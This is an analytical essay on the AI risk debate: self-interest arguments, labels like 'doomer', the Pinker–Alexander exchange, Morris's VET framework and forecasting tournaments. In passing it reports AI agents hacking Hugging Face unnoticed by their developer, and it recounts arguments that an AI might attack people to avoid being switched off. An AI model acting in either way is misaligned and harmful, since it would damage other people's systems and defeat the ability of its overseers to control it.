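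In a separate study of the abortion debate, both sides again usually overestimated their differences. However, both slightly underestimated the gap over whether stricter laws would have benefits, such as wider use of birth control. Participants also thought politics had influenced their own views less than other people's, including those of people on their own side.

Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) cite this research to support their hypothesis that opponents in many political debates have more common ground than they recognize. The same may be true of debates about AI, since the workshop that brought together supporters of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* found surprisingly little disagreement about the near future. But some gaps are real. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned and skeptical groups gave their own probabilities of catastrophe, which differed 250-fold.

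### Who gains from which claim

The most common charge is that warnings about AI are marketing. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (The Batch, 2025) that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to "gin up investor interest", and that companies training large models had pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily. The charge about regulation dates back to at least 2023, when Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote in *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security) that the rules Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg wanted would probably "preserve the market position of leading AI companies".

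Others accuse the industry of playing down the danger. The notes to Shapira's podcast *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* describe an essay in which Wright accuses a "pro-AI lobby" of smearing critics as "China stooges". The notes also link to a report that Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed out of a second $25 million donation to a pro-AI political fund. People who have invested in AI have a reason to want voters and politicians to stay calm.

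Skeptics and critics of AI can have professional interests too. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* claims that Hollywood unions oppose generative AI to protect jobs, just as the dockworkers' union opposes automated ports. In Digital Liturgies' *About that viral AI article*, a skeptical book editor admits to "economic, ideological, and aesthetic biases against AI hype" and says he supports his family by working with words.

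Alarm can also bring people money, companionship or excitement. Shapira interviews the researcher Alex Turner in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, an episode of *Doom Debates*, a podcast that asks its audience for donations. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) accepts that safety researchers believe what they say, but suspects they also take "a perverse form of *pleasure*" in imagining the apocalypse. He says he isn't judging whether their predictions are true.

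### Pinker and Alexander

In a public exchange in autumn 2026, participants mixed arguments about AI with complaints about the people making them. The psychologist Steven Pinker had already attributed alarm about AI partly to the movements its believers associated with. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said that people worried about AI shared "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruism movements. He meant the habit of building long chains of abstract reasoning on dubious assumptions.

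In September 2026 Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, and on 26 September he argued in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". According to a Chinese news summary (IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*), he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected companies to release them so recklessly. He also found it ironic that many of the people driving the race had come from the community that warned about it.

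Alexander responded to Pinker's arguments first, then to his conduct. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", although Pinker had denied making personal attacks. Alexander also pointed out that Pinker had wrongly doubted further progress at several earlier stages of AI. This second criticism is better because readers can check it and use it to judge how far to trust Pinker's forecasts, whatever his motives.

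Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. He said that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that each generation of AI has been better than the last at almost everything, and cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on any given test. This is good evidence that AI's abilities tend to improve together. But it doesn't show how fast AI could learn things that require slow experiments, and neither man's character bears on that question.

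Their practical proposals were closer than the quarrel suggests. Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent, wants better safety research and international agreements to slow AI down. Pinker thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction, but he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Pinker (2026) continued the argument on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay on intelligence, altruism and the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

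### When a motive weakens a claim

Most accusations of interest rely on the same short argument:

1. The speaker gains if people believe the claim.
2. The speaker would therefore make the claim whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that the speaker makes it is weak evidence that it is true.

The third step follows from the second. If a company would be just as likely to warn about a harmless AI system as about a dangerous one, its warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind. The table uses invented numbers for a listener who initially thinks a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous.

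| Speaker | Chance of a warning if it is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is harmless | Likelihood ratio | Listener's credence after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns regardless of the facts | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| Has an interest but responds to evidence | 90% | 45% | 2 | 18% |
| Has no interest | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

At worst, a speaker's motive cancels the support that their statement gives to a claim, leaving the listener with no more or less reason to believe it than before. The motive doesn't make the claim false. For example, vaccine makers profit when people believe that vaccines work, and many vaccines do work.

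A warning would be evidence against danger only if the company was more likely to warn about a harmless system than a dangerous one. This could happen if lawyers silenced the company whenever the danger was real. But a critic would need evidence of that as well as of a profit motive, and even then the warning would only lower the probability of danger, not rule it out.

The second step is the weak one, because people who gain from a claim don't necessarily lie about it or even misjudge it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) tests this step for the AI companies, pointing out that most of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation. Over half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. Most of the people AI Impacts contacts don't reply, so worried people may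 be overrepresented. But the companies' profits can't easily explain so much concern among academics.

He also argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby gives examples in his interview with Mounk, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind, met at a lecture on safety, and the early talks about founding OpenAI in 2015 were all about safety. A company's share price can't have caused a belief its founder held before the company existed, though it could make the founder slower to drop the belief if the evidence changed.

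Alexander concludes that the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". His evidence counts strongly against the idea that the whole concern is a marketing campaign, but it doesn't rule out that some companies have exaggerated a danger to attract customers, so Ng's charge, which was about a few entrepreneurs, could still be true.

The argument from motive works best when a listener has nothing but the speaker's word. If a company announced that its new model was too powerful to release and published no tests, a skeptic could reasonably ignore the announcement. The argument works badly when other people can check the facts. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. Someone who suspects OpenAI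 of exaggerating its models' powers doesn't have to take the company's word that the hack happened.

Explaining a belief by where it came from has the same weakness. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, a September 2026 interview with Mounk, the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that people take seriously mainly because of science fiction. If films would have made people afraid of AI whether or not it was dangerous, the fear is poor evidence of danger. But an origin in fiction doesn't show that the danger is unreal, since novelists also wrote about trips to the Moon long before anyone built a rocket that could get there.

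Some critics can find a motive for anything a company says about AI. If it warns of danger, they call the warning marketing, and if it says that AI is safe, they say the company is trying to reassure investors. They may be right to ignore both statements, but they then have to judge the danger from other evidence.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A warning is harder to explain by self-interest when the speaker loses by giving it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Police have arrested activists from the group Stop AI for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates. Wennerberg says nobody would accuse these activists of not really believing in the apocalypse.

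Such sacrifices are good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Suppose an employee has a 30 percent chance of becoming convinced that disaster is coming if the danger is real, and a 15 percent chance if it isn't, because many of her colleagues are worried anyway. If only convinced employees resign in protest, and they are equally likely to do so whether or not the danger is real, her resignation is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Giving up a larger salary would be stronger evidence that she is sincere, but it wouldn't raise that ratio.

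Large companies will also have some resignations by chance. If each of 3,000 employees had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving with a public warning even though the technology was safe, the chance of at least one warning would be 95 percent. If real danger tripled each person's chance, at least one warning would be almost certain. So hearing that someone has resigned with a warning is only weak evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. The number of resignations would be more informative, unless the employees had persuaded one another.

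A personal sacrifice also has to be connected to the claim it is used to support. Alex Turner, who worked on the theorem about power-seeking, resigned from Google DeepMind and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent. But he left over a Pentagon contract that he said had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. His resignation is strong evidence that he cares about those restrictions, but much weaker evidence for his 25 percent estimate.

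Companies can also lose sales by acting on their warnings. OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 that it would withhold its latest model because of safety concerns, which is difficult to explain as a sales technique, since it can't sell a model it withholds. It might have had other selfish reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or regulators. But a company that fears being sued over a model probably thinks the model could do harm, so even a selfish decision to withhold it is some evidence of danger.

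People who have made sacrifices to give a warning can still get the details wrong. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes left-leaning critics who dismissed Coxon's warning on the grounds that AI companies are "just trying to scare us". Marcus, a prominent skeptic of current AI, instead considered what Coxon had said. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account of how people at the two companies think "disconcerting (and plausible)".

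## What the labels "doomer" and "hyper" do to the debate

Marcus could accept part of Coxon's warning and reject the rest because he considered its claims one at a time. People who call someone a "doomer" or "hyper" judge all of that person's claims at once. Such labels could make the argument about AI harder to settle in four ways: people may merge different claims, treat a forecast as an identity, dismiss arguments without answering them, and use the labels to work out which side is theirs. There is plenty of evidence for the first effect, but the evidence for the other three is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite.

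### Where the words came from

"Doomer" is older than the dispute about AI. In the 2000s, members of internet forums about oil supplies used it for people who expected civilization to collapse once oil became scarce, and some of those people accepted the name. Around 2018 it also became the name of a cartoon meme about a young man who has given up on the future. The word sounds like "boomer", which younger people use to mock their elders.

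After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the word "doomer" spread to arguments about AI. The technology blog Techdirt ran *The AI Doomers' Playbook* under the heading "don't-be-a-doomer dept" and blamed the press for making "AI Doomerism" mainstream. By 2026 the word had reached national politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blamed "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. New variants keep appearing. According to Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'*, the computer scientist Cal Newport coined "doom trolling" for AI companies' own frightening messages.

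"Accelerationist" began as a criticism too. In 2010 the theorist Benjamin Noys popularized "accelerationism" as a name for an idea he opposed, that people should push capitalism to its limits. In 2022 some technologists adopted the word and founded "effective accelerationism", a movement for developing AI and other technology faster. "Booster" is an old American word for someone who promotes their home town, and "hype" is slang for exaggerated publicity. "Denier" recalls Holocaust denial and came into the debate about AI from the one about climate change.

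| Label | Who accepts it | What it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Doomer | A few people, often as a joke | Thinking a catastrophe possible, thinking it nearly certain, or having given up |
| Accelerationist | Members of the movement | Wanting faster progress, opposing regulation, or believing that technology is good for society |
| Booster, hyper | Hardly anyone | Expecting AI to become very powerful, expecting it to do good, or promoting it for money |
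| Denier | Hardly anyone | Doubting that AI works well, or doubting that it is dangerous |

A person can be a "denier" in one of the word's two senses but not the other. For example, someone who thinks AI will soon cure most diseases may also think it carries no serious risk.

### What "doomer" leaves out

Suppose Nina gives AI a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, Oscar gives it 95 percent, and Paul, a skeptic, gives it 1 percent. Many people would call both Nina and Oscar doomers, but Nina disagrees more with Oscar than with Paul. Her odds are 1 to 9, Paul's are 1 to 99, and Oscar's are 19 to 1. Paul would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach Nina's view, and Nina would need evidence with a ratio of 171 to reach Oscar's.

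Nina and Oscar may not want the same policy either. If a catastrophe would do five times as much harm as a successful AI project would do good, the project is worthwhile as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1/6, or about 17 percent. In that case, Nina should support the project and Oscar should oppose it.

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, from a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, separates three views that can earn someone the name:

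- extinction caused by AI is plausible enough to be worth making sacrifices to prevent;
- it is highly probable, but people should still try to prevent it;
- it is inevitable, and trying to prevent it is pointless.

Nina holds the first view and Oscar the second. Very few people hold the third view about AI, although "doomer" often means that in arguments about the climate. By the widest meaning, about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey are doomers. People occasionally use the word for someone who thinks AI will never be very capable, which is almost the opposite of what Oscar believes.

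Journalists also group these views together. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, lists both Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky as doomers. Amodei runs a company that builds some of the most powerful AI, and Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. The guide's opposing camp includes both investors who want AI to advance as fast as possible and Yann LeCun, who expects it to advance gradually.

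The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* acknowledges that some "AI Doomers" want a complete halt while Anthropic wants to keep building, but it concludes that they "fundamentally agree" that they should be in charge. Their demands are incompatible, and a shared label makes it easier to assume they share a motive.

Merging claims could entrench a dispute. A critic who refutes Oscar's 95 percent may think he has answered Nina too. Nina never claimed 95 percent, so she concludes that the critic hasn't listened to her. These examples show that people do merge the claims, but not how often this misleads readers.

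### When a forecast becomes an identity

The essayist Paul Graham has argued that people can't argue usefully about anything that has become part of their identity, which is why arguments about politics and religion go so badly. A label like "doomer" can make a forecast part of someone's identity too. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent and then sees evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her estimate should fall to 12.5 percent, which is an ordinary correction. But if her friends proudly call themselves doomers and use the word for anyone above 20 percent, making that correction also means leaving the group.

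In psychology, social identity theory holds that people treat the groups they belong to as extensions of themselves, so they can take criticism of the group as a personal attack. Most of the evidence about public arguments comes from studies of political parties, which people often support for decades. Opinions about AI are newer and may be easier to change.

Replacing "doomer" with a number such as "95 percent" may not fully solve the problem. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* mentions a critic who argues that announcing a high probability of doom marks the speaker as a member of a particular social group.

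Some people with well-known positions do change their minds in public, as Lifland did about dates and Pinker did about language models. But Lifland moved further in the direction his colleagues already leaned, and Pinker is still a skeptic, so neither had to change sides. People who have changed sides would be better evidence, especially if someone recorded how their old friends treated them afterwards.

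### Whether a label discredits an idea

Calling an idea a "conspiracy theory" did not make people believe it less in two experiments, though you might expect it to if labels let people dismiss ideas without answering them. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), Wood asked 150 people to judge how likely various historical and speculative theories were. They found the theories just as likely under the heading "conspiracy theories" as under "ideas". In the second experiment, 802 people read a news article about an invented scandal, and calling the accusations a conspiracy theory again did not reduce belief in them.

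Karen Douglas, a social psychologist, and her team later got a similar result with general statements about secret groups running the world. According to the British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing*, calling a statement a conspiracy theory made no difference to how believable, serious or controversial people found it. PsyPost reports that Douglas's team proposed that people instead use the label because they already disbelieve the claim. Similarly, a skeptic who says "doomerism" may be expressing a conclusion he had already reached for other reasons, good or bad.

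These results are evidence against the idea that a label does harm by persuading the audience. They are much weaker evidence about whether it gives the person who uses it an excuse to ignore the argument. Wood measured belief in a claim, but someone who dismisses a "doomer" may never read the argument. Unlike "conspiracy theory", "doomer" also describes a person rather than an idea, and readers might think less of the person without changing their minds about the idea.

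People on both sides can use the label as an excuse to ignore arguments. Someone who takes "doomer" as an insult may decide that anyone who uses it isn't serious and skip what that person has to say. To measure the label's effect, a researcher could give experts the same essay, describing its author to some as a doomer and to others as a scientist who puts the risk at 10 percent. The researcher could record how long they read and how many of the essay's arguments they answer.

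### How insults affect onlookers

Public insults can also affect people who are only watching the debate. In one of the closest tests, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014), in *The "Nasty Effect"*, had a representative sample of Americans read blog comments about nanotechnology. Rude comments, a category that includes name-calling, pushed readers' views of the risks further apart. Readers divided according to how religious they were and whether they already supported the technology.

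Anderson and her colleagues chose nanotechnology because most people knew little about it. Anderson, quoted by UW-Madison, explained that people often judge an unfamiliar issue by a value they already hold, such as religious belief or trust in science. A quarrel in the comments may encourage them to rely on that value instead of the information in front of them.

The effect may not be reliable. *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), a replication at the University of Zurich, randomly assigned 162 people to read comments about either nanotechnology or nuclear power. Rude comments polarized opinion about nuclear power, depending on people's earlier attitudes, but the study found no effect for nanotechnology. With only about 80 people for each technology, it could easily have missed a modest effect. The nuclear power result suggests that rudeness can polarize opinion even about a technology most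 people already know something about.

People can also divide over a technology when no one is being rude. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* describes a 2009 experiment in which Dan Kahan and his colleagues studied 1,850 people and gave some of them balanced information about nanotechnology. Those who received the information interpreted it according to their cultural outlook, meaning their general views about how society should work. Other commentators had expected people to grow more comfortable with the technology as they learned about it. So even if AI experts stopped using labels, the public might still divide over a fair summary of the evidence.

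Political scientists have tested the effects of derogatory comments more directly. Heterodox Academy's *The Polarizing Effects of Online Partisan Criticism* describes two experiments that Elizabeth Suhay, Emily Bello-Pardo and Brianna Maurer published in 2018. All participants read a news article about a dispute between Democrats and Republicans, followed by two negative comments that mentioned neither party. Some then saw three more comments attacking Democrats, and others saw three attacking Republicans.

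In the first experiment, with 424 participants, the partisan attacks on average made people favor their own party more strongly over the other. Republicans and independents who had read attacks on Republicans accounted for the effect, while Democrats hardly reacted. The result for Republicans is uncertain because they made up only 13 percent of the sample, about 55 people across three groups. The second experiment, with 542 participants and equal numbers from each party, found a similar pattern. Attacks on Republicans also made Republicans and independents happier at the idea of a relative marrying a Republican. Members of both parties cared more about living among like-minded people after reading attacks on their own side.

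The effect of an insult depends on which side it comes from. In an experiment on partisan media by the Polarization Research Lab, people who saw incivility from the other side came to like their own party more and the opposing party less. Incivility from their own side had the opposite effect. If the AI debate works the same way, a skeptic who sneers at doomers may make worried people more hostile to skeptics and some fellow skeptics less loyal to their own side.

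These experiments tested students and members of the public, not AI researchers, and most participants had little at stake in the subject. An expert knows the arguments, so three rude comments may have no effect on her, but if she has built a career on one answer, she may take an insult to her side more personally. The political experiments measured dislike and a wish for distance, but two experts can dislike each other intensely without either changing a forecast. Dislike would still slow the debate if it stopped them from meeting or reading each other's work.

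### "Denier" and "alarmist" in the climate debate

People who argue about the climate have fought over labels for longer. In 2015 the Associated Press told its journalists to stop using "skeptic" and "denier" for people who reject mainstream climate science. Scientists had objected that skepticism is part of their job, and people who rejected the science had objected that "denier" suggested Holocaust denial. The agency recommended "climate change doubters" or a longer description.

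Saffron O'Neill and Maxwell Boykoff, who study climate communication, had argued in a 2010 letter, *Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?*, that using one word for people with very different views would polarize the debate further and reduce news coverage to finger-pointing. The opposing label, "alarmist", has the same problem, since it can refer to both a scientist who reports the standard estimate of warming and an activist who expects civilization to end. But O'Neill and Boykoff were offering a judgement rather than reporting an experiment, and the agency's new rule isn't evidence that changing a word makes people less hostile.

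The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, so "denier" at least describes someone who rejects a well-supported finding. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about catastrophe, so calling an opponent an "AI risk denier" treats a disputed question as settled.

### The case for keeping labels

People use labels partly because they are short. "Person who thinks AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction" won't fit in a headline. Accelerationists chose their own name, so using it isn't rude. Some labels also describe beliefs that go together. "Doomer" may convey more than a probability alone would, because it can mean someone who expects AI to improve suddenly, thinks alignment is very hard and wants development to stop.

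There is no obvious replacement for "doomer". "AI pessimist" would include critics who think AI mainly harms workers and minorities and who strongly reject warnings of extinction. "AI safety" now covers research on many problems besides extinction. Yudkowsky has promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is precise, but few people have adopted it.

A word can also be useful even if its boundaries are vague. Alexander makes this point about "intelligence" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. People may disagree about whether someone short and fat is bigger than someone tall and thin, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than either. "Doomer" likewise fits Oscar fairly well, but it doesn't fit people like Nina, who are far more common among researchers.

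The labels also make the clusters seem tighter than they are, since many people in Field's survey held views from both of his clusters. A label is therefore safest for a group whose members chose it or a cluster the writer defines, and riskiest as a guess about what one person believes.

Labels may also be more a symptom than a cause. People on social media compete for their followers' approval, and if "doomer" disappeared they would probably find another insult. That is a good reason not to expect much from a campaign against the word, but the label still describes Nina poorly.

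### Naming the claim and its probability

The simplest alternative to a label is to say what someone believes. "Nina gives a 10 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and she wants the government to license large AI projects" is longer than "Nina is a doomer", but it lets a reader disagree with the probability, the date or the policy separately, and Nina can change her mind about one of them without giving up the others.

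People's descriptions of themselves are no substitute for their probability estimates. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability of doom, she said she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was "more like 15%", which is higher than Nina's estimate.

Rob Bensinger, who has worked with Yudkowsky, suggested a compromise in which each label has a range of probabilities attached. AISafety.info gives the ranges:

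| Bensinger's label | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | Below 2% |
| AGI-wary | About 2 to 20% |
| AGI-alarmed | About 20 to 80% |
| AGI-grim | Above 80% |

Bensinger's terms would separate Nina, who is wary, from Oscar, who is grim. The scheme also has separate terms for people's views on whether and when to build AGI, so that a probability doesn't imply a policy. But Carlsmith's estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood, so his label could have changed from fractionalist to wary from one day to the next. The lowest range also includes estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, such as 0.001 and 1 percent. The terms haven't caught on, and anyone who knows which one applies could give a rough probability instead.

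A scale avoids sharp boundaries but can still group different beliefs together. The website Doom or Bloom places the journalist Ed Zitron between Daniel Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton on its scale from doom to bloom. Zitron thinks the AI industry is a financial bubble built on a product that doesn't work well enough, whereas Kokotajlo and Hinton fear that AI will work too well. All three expect bad results, so a single scale can't separate them.

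### Morris's VET framework

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, deals with this problem in *VET* (2026) by sorting statements about AI on three scales. Valence is how good or bad the speaker thinks AI is, effectiveness is how well they think it works, and trajectory is how fast they expect it to change things. She uses the scales to describe four common positions in American media.

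| Position | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, Gary Marcus |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

The framework makes some real disagreements easier to see. Hype and Doom differ about whether AI will be good for people but agree that it is powerful and improving quickly, so new evidence of rapid progress supports both. Yudkowsky and Bender are both very negative about AI, but the same evidence would count against Bender's view. Morris also divides trajectory into technical progress, adoption and effects on society. This distinction is useful for cases like self-driving taxis, which have spread much more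 slowly than people predicted even though, she reports, they have better safety records than human drivers.

But VET doesn't include a probability, so it can't clearly classify Nina. She thinks AI is powerful and improving fast, and she expects a good outcome with 90 percent probability and a terrible one with 10 percent. Her valence could be positive or negative, so she could fall under either Hype or Doom. Morris's own examples have the same problem, since Altman, Amodei and Hinton all appear in her discussions of both positions. Altman and Amodei have written essays about AI's enormous benefits and also signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Morris recognizes that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero.

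Morris also uses the framework to argue that each position exaggerates, but that claim needs evidence the scales don't provide. For example, she warns that Doom may lead the public to overestimate "extremely low-probability events", but the main dispute is over whether extinction is extremely improbable. She also says that Denial seems contradictory because it holds that AI is both ineffective and harmful. But a hiring program can harm people because it works badly and employers use it anyway.

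Her criticism of Normalcy is stronger on technical progress than on adoption. She points out that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model after the model found many serious security flaws in widely used software, and that AI has solved old problems in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both facts and still expect most businesses to take decades to reorganize around AI.

Morris raises a common complaint against Doom, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. But she cites 2025 research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi suggesting that such talk increases the public's fear of extinction without reducing their concern about AI's other risks. People who warn about different dangers may therefore be competing for attention less than they think.

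Three of Morris's four names, Hype, Doom and Denial, are still labels few people would accept. Her scales are more useful because they let a reader ask how well someone thinks AI works, how fast they expect it to spread and how likely they think each outcome is, without assigning that person to a camp. Morris doesn't test whether the framework helps people judge claims about AI. A simple start would be to have several people separately rate the same fifty statements. If they often disagreed about where to put Amodei, the ratings would partly reflect their own opinions of him.

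## Bringing opponents together to exchange arguments

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether arguing changes people's minds about the dangers of AI. In 2022 it rewarded a large group of forecasters for persuading one another, and in 2023 it asked 22 people who strongly disagreed to work out why. Neither project brought the two sides much closer, but the second suggested that they disagree more about when AI will become dangerous than about whether it ever will.

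### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. (A summary by Rose Hadshar and the Institute reverses these numbers, but it also lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.) Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and each team summarized its members' main arguments. Some argued that an AI would gain little from hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others argued that it might attack people to stop them switching it off, and that it would need to succeed only once.

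The Institute couldn't just pay people for accurate forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect if it happened. A forecaster who gave extinction no chance at all would get a perfect score as long as humanity survived. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money instead rewarded participants for persuading others with good arguments, predicting smaller disasters that might come before extinction, such as a limited nuclear exchange, or guessing what other people would forecast.

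*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls this last method reciprocal scoring. For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. To do well, they had to understand how the other side thought. The superforecasters scored better than the experts, which Hadshar attributes to their more accurate predictions of other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their advantage may have come from knowing one another.

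The table shows the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10 percent of people within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
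| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times for 2100.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

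The first of these patterns is weak evidence of bias, because someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimates are stronger evidence, because participants had a financial incentive to guess correctly. The most worried participants seem to have thought that others' views were closer to their own than they were, whereas psychologists have found that people in political disputes usually overestimate how far apart the two sides are.

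A survey after the tournament gave early evidence that the superforecasters and experts disagreed partly about timing. The superforecasters who answered had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, and the experts at 2 percent, about nine times as high. When asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they raised these estimates to 1 and 6 percent. The survey used AGI to mean cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that changes the world as much as that would. On the same assumption, they put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3 and 7 percent, so the experts' estimate was a little over twice the superforecasters'. This comparison is rough because only 23 experts answered and the survey didn't define extinction in detail.

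Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected several criticisms of the tournament in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI and had too little time to absorb them among so many other questions. One participant said people posted fewer comments as the months passed, and another hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, a more intensive discussion among better-prepared people should have worked better.

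### Adversarial collaboration in other sciences

The Institute's next project was an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together, agreeing in advance on the questions or tests that bear on their dispute. Daniel Kahneman promoted the method and argued in 2003 that it would help make science more cumulative. Scientists who disagree usually run separate studies and may use the same word for different things, so each side can go on collecting results that support it. In an adversarial collaboration, each side has to describe the other's view fairly and say beforehand which results would move it toward that view. A neutral umpire often makes sure that both sides do this.

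Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked people who had tried adversarial collaboration what it was like. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects took part. Most said it was harder than an ordinary project of similar size, often because opponents argued at length over how to measure things. But serious conflicts were rare, and most thought the research was very good and said they would do it again.

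Few people gave up their original theory. When Isch and colleagues asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, some said yes, some said no, and some gave answers in between. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Another reported that one of their own team's analysis choices had partly caused the conflicting results. Others learned that the two sides' theories held under different conditions.

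These answers probably make the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues knew of one project whose members had given up and published separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration responded. Philip Tetlock also worked on both of the Institute's AI projects, so he isn't a neutral judge of the method.

One completed project addressed a long argument in political psychology about whose beliefs respond least to evidence. Some researchers thought it was conservatives, some thought it was people at both political extremes, and others thought left and right were equally rigid. Bowes and colleagues (2025) tested all three ideas in two American studies with 6,181 participants, reported in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*. Their subtitle summarizes the result as "the answer depends on the question". None of the three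 ideas won, but the result gives researchers a reason to stop looking for a single answer.

The method works less well when theories explain very different things. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, points out that an experiment may test one theory directly and have little to do with another. Supporters of the second theory can still make a prediction by adding extra assumptions, but they will have little confidence in it, and its failure will be only weak evidence against their theory. If the researchers insist on a test for which every theory makes a prediction, they may choose one that isn't central to any theory. Disputes about AI have the same problem, because someone who expects a catastrophe in 2060 and someone who expects none may predict the same events for next year.

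Researchers have also begun to use AI in these projects. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it in a psychology dispute over how much members of minorities stand out to other people (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). An AI could, for example, suggest tests that neither side had thought of. It might be less welcome as a judge in a dispute about AI risk, because some participants would distrust the system and others the company that made it.

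### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

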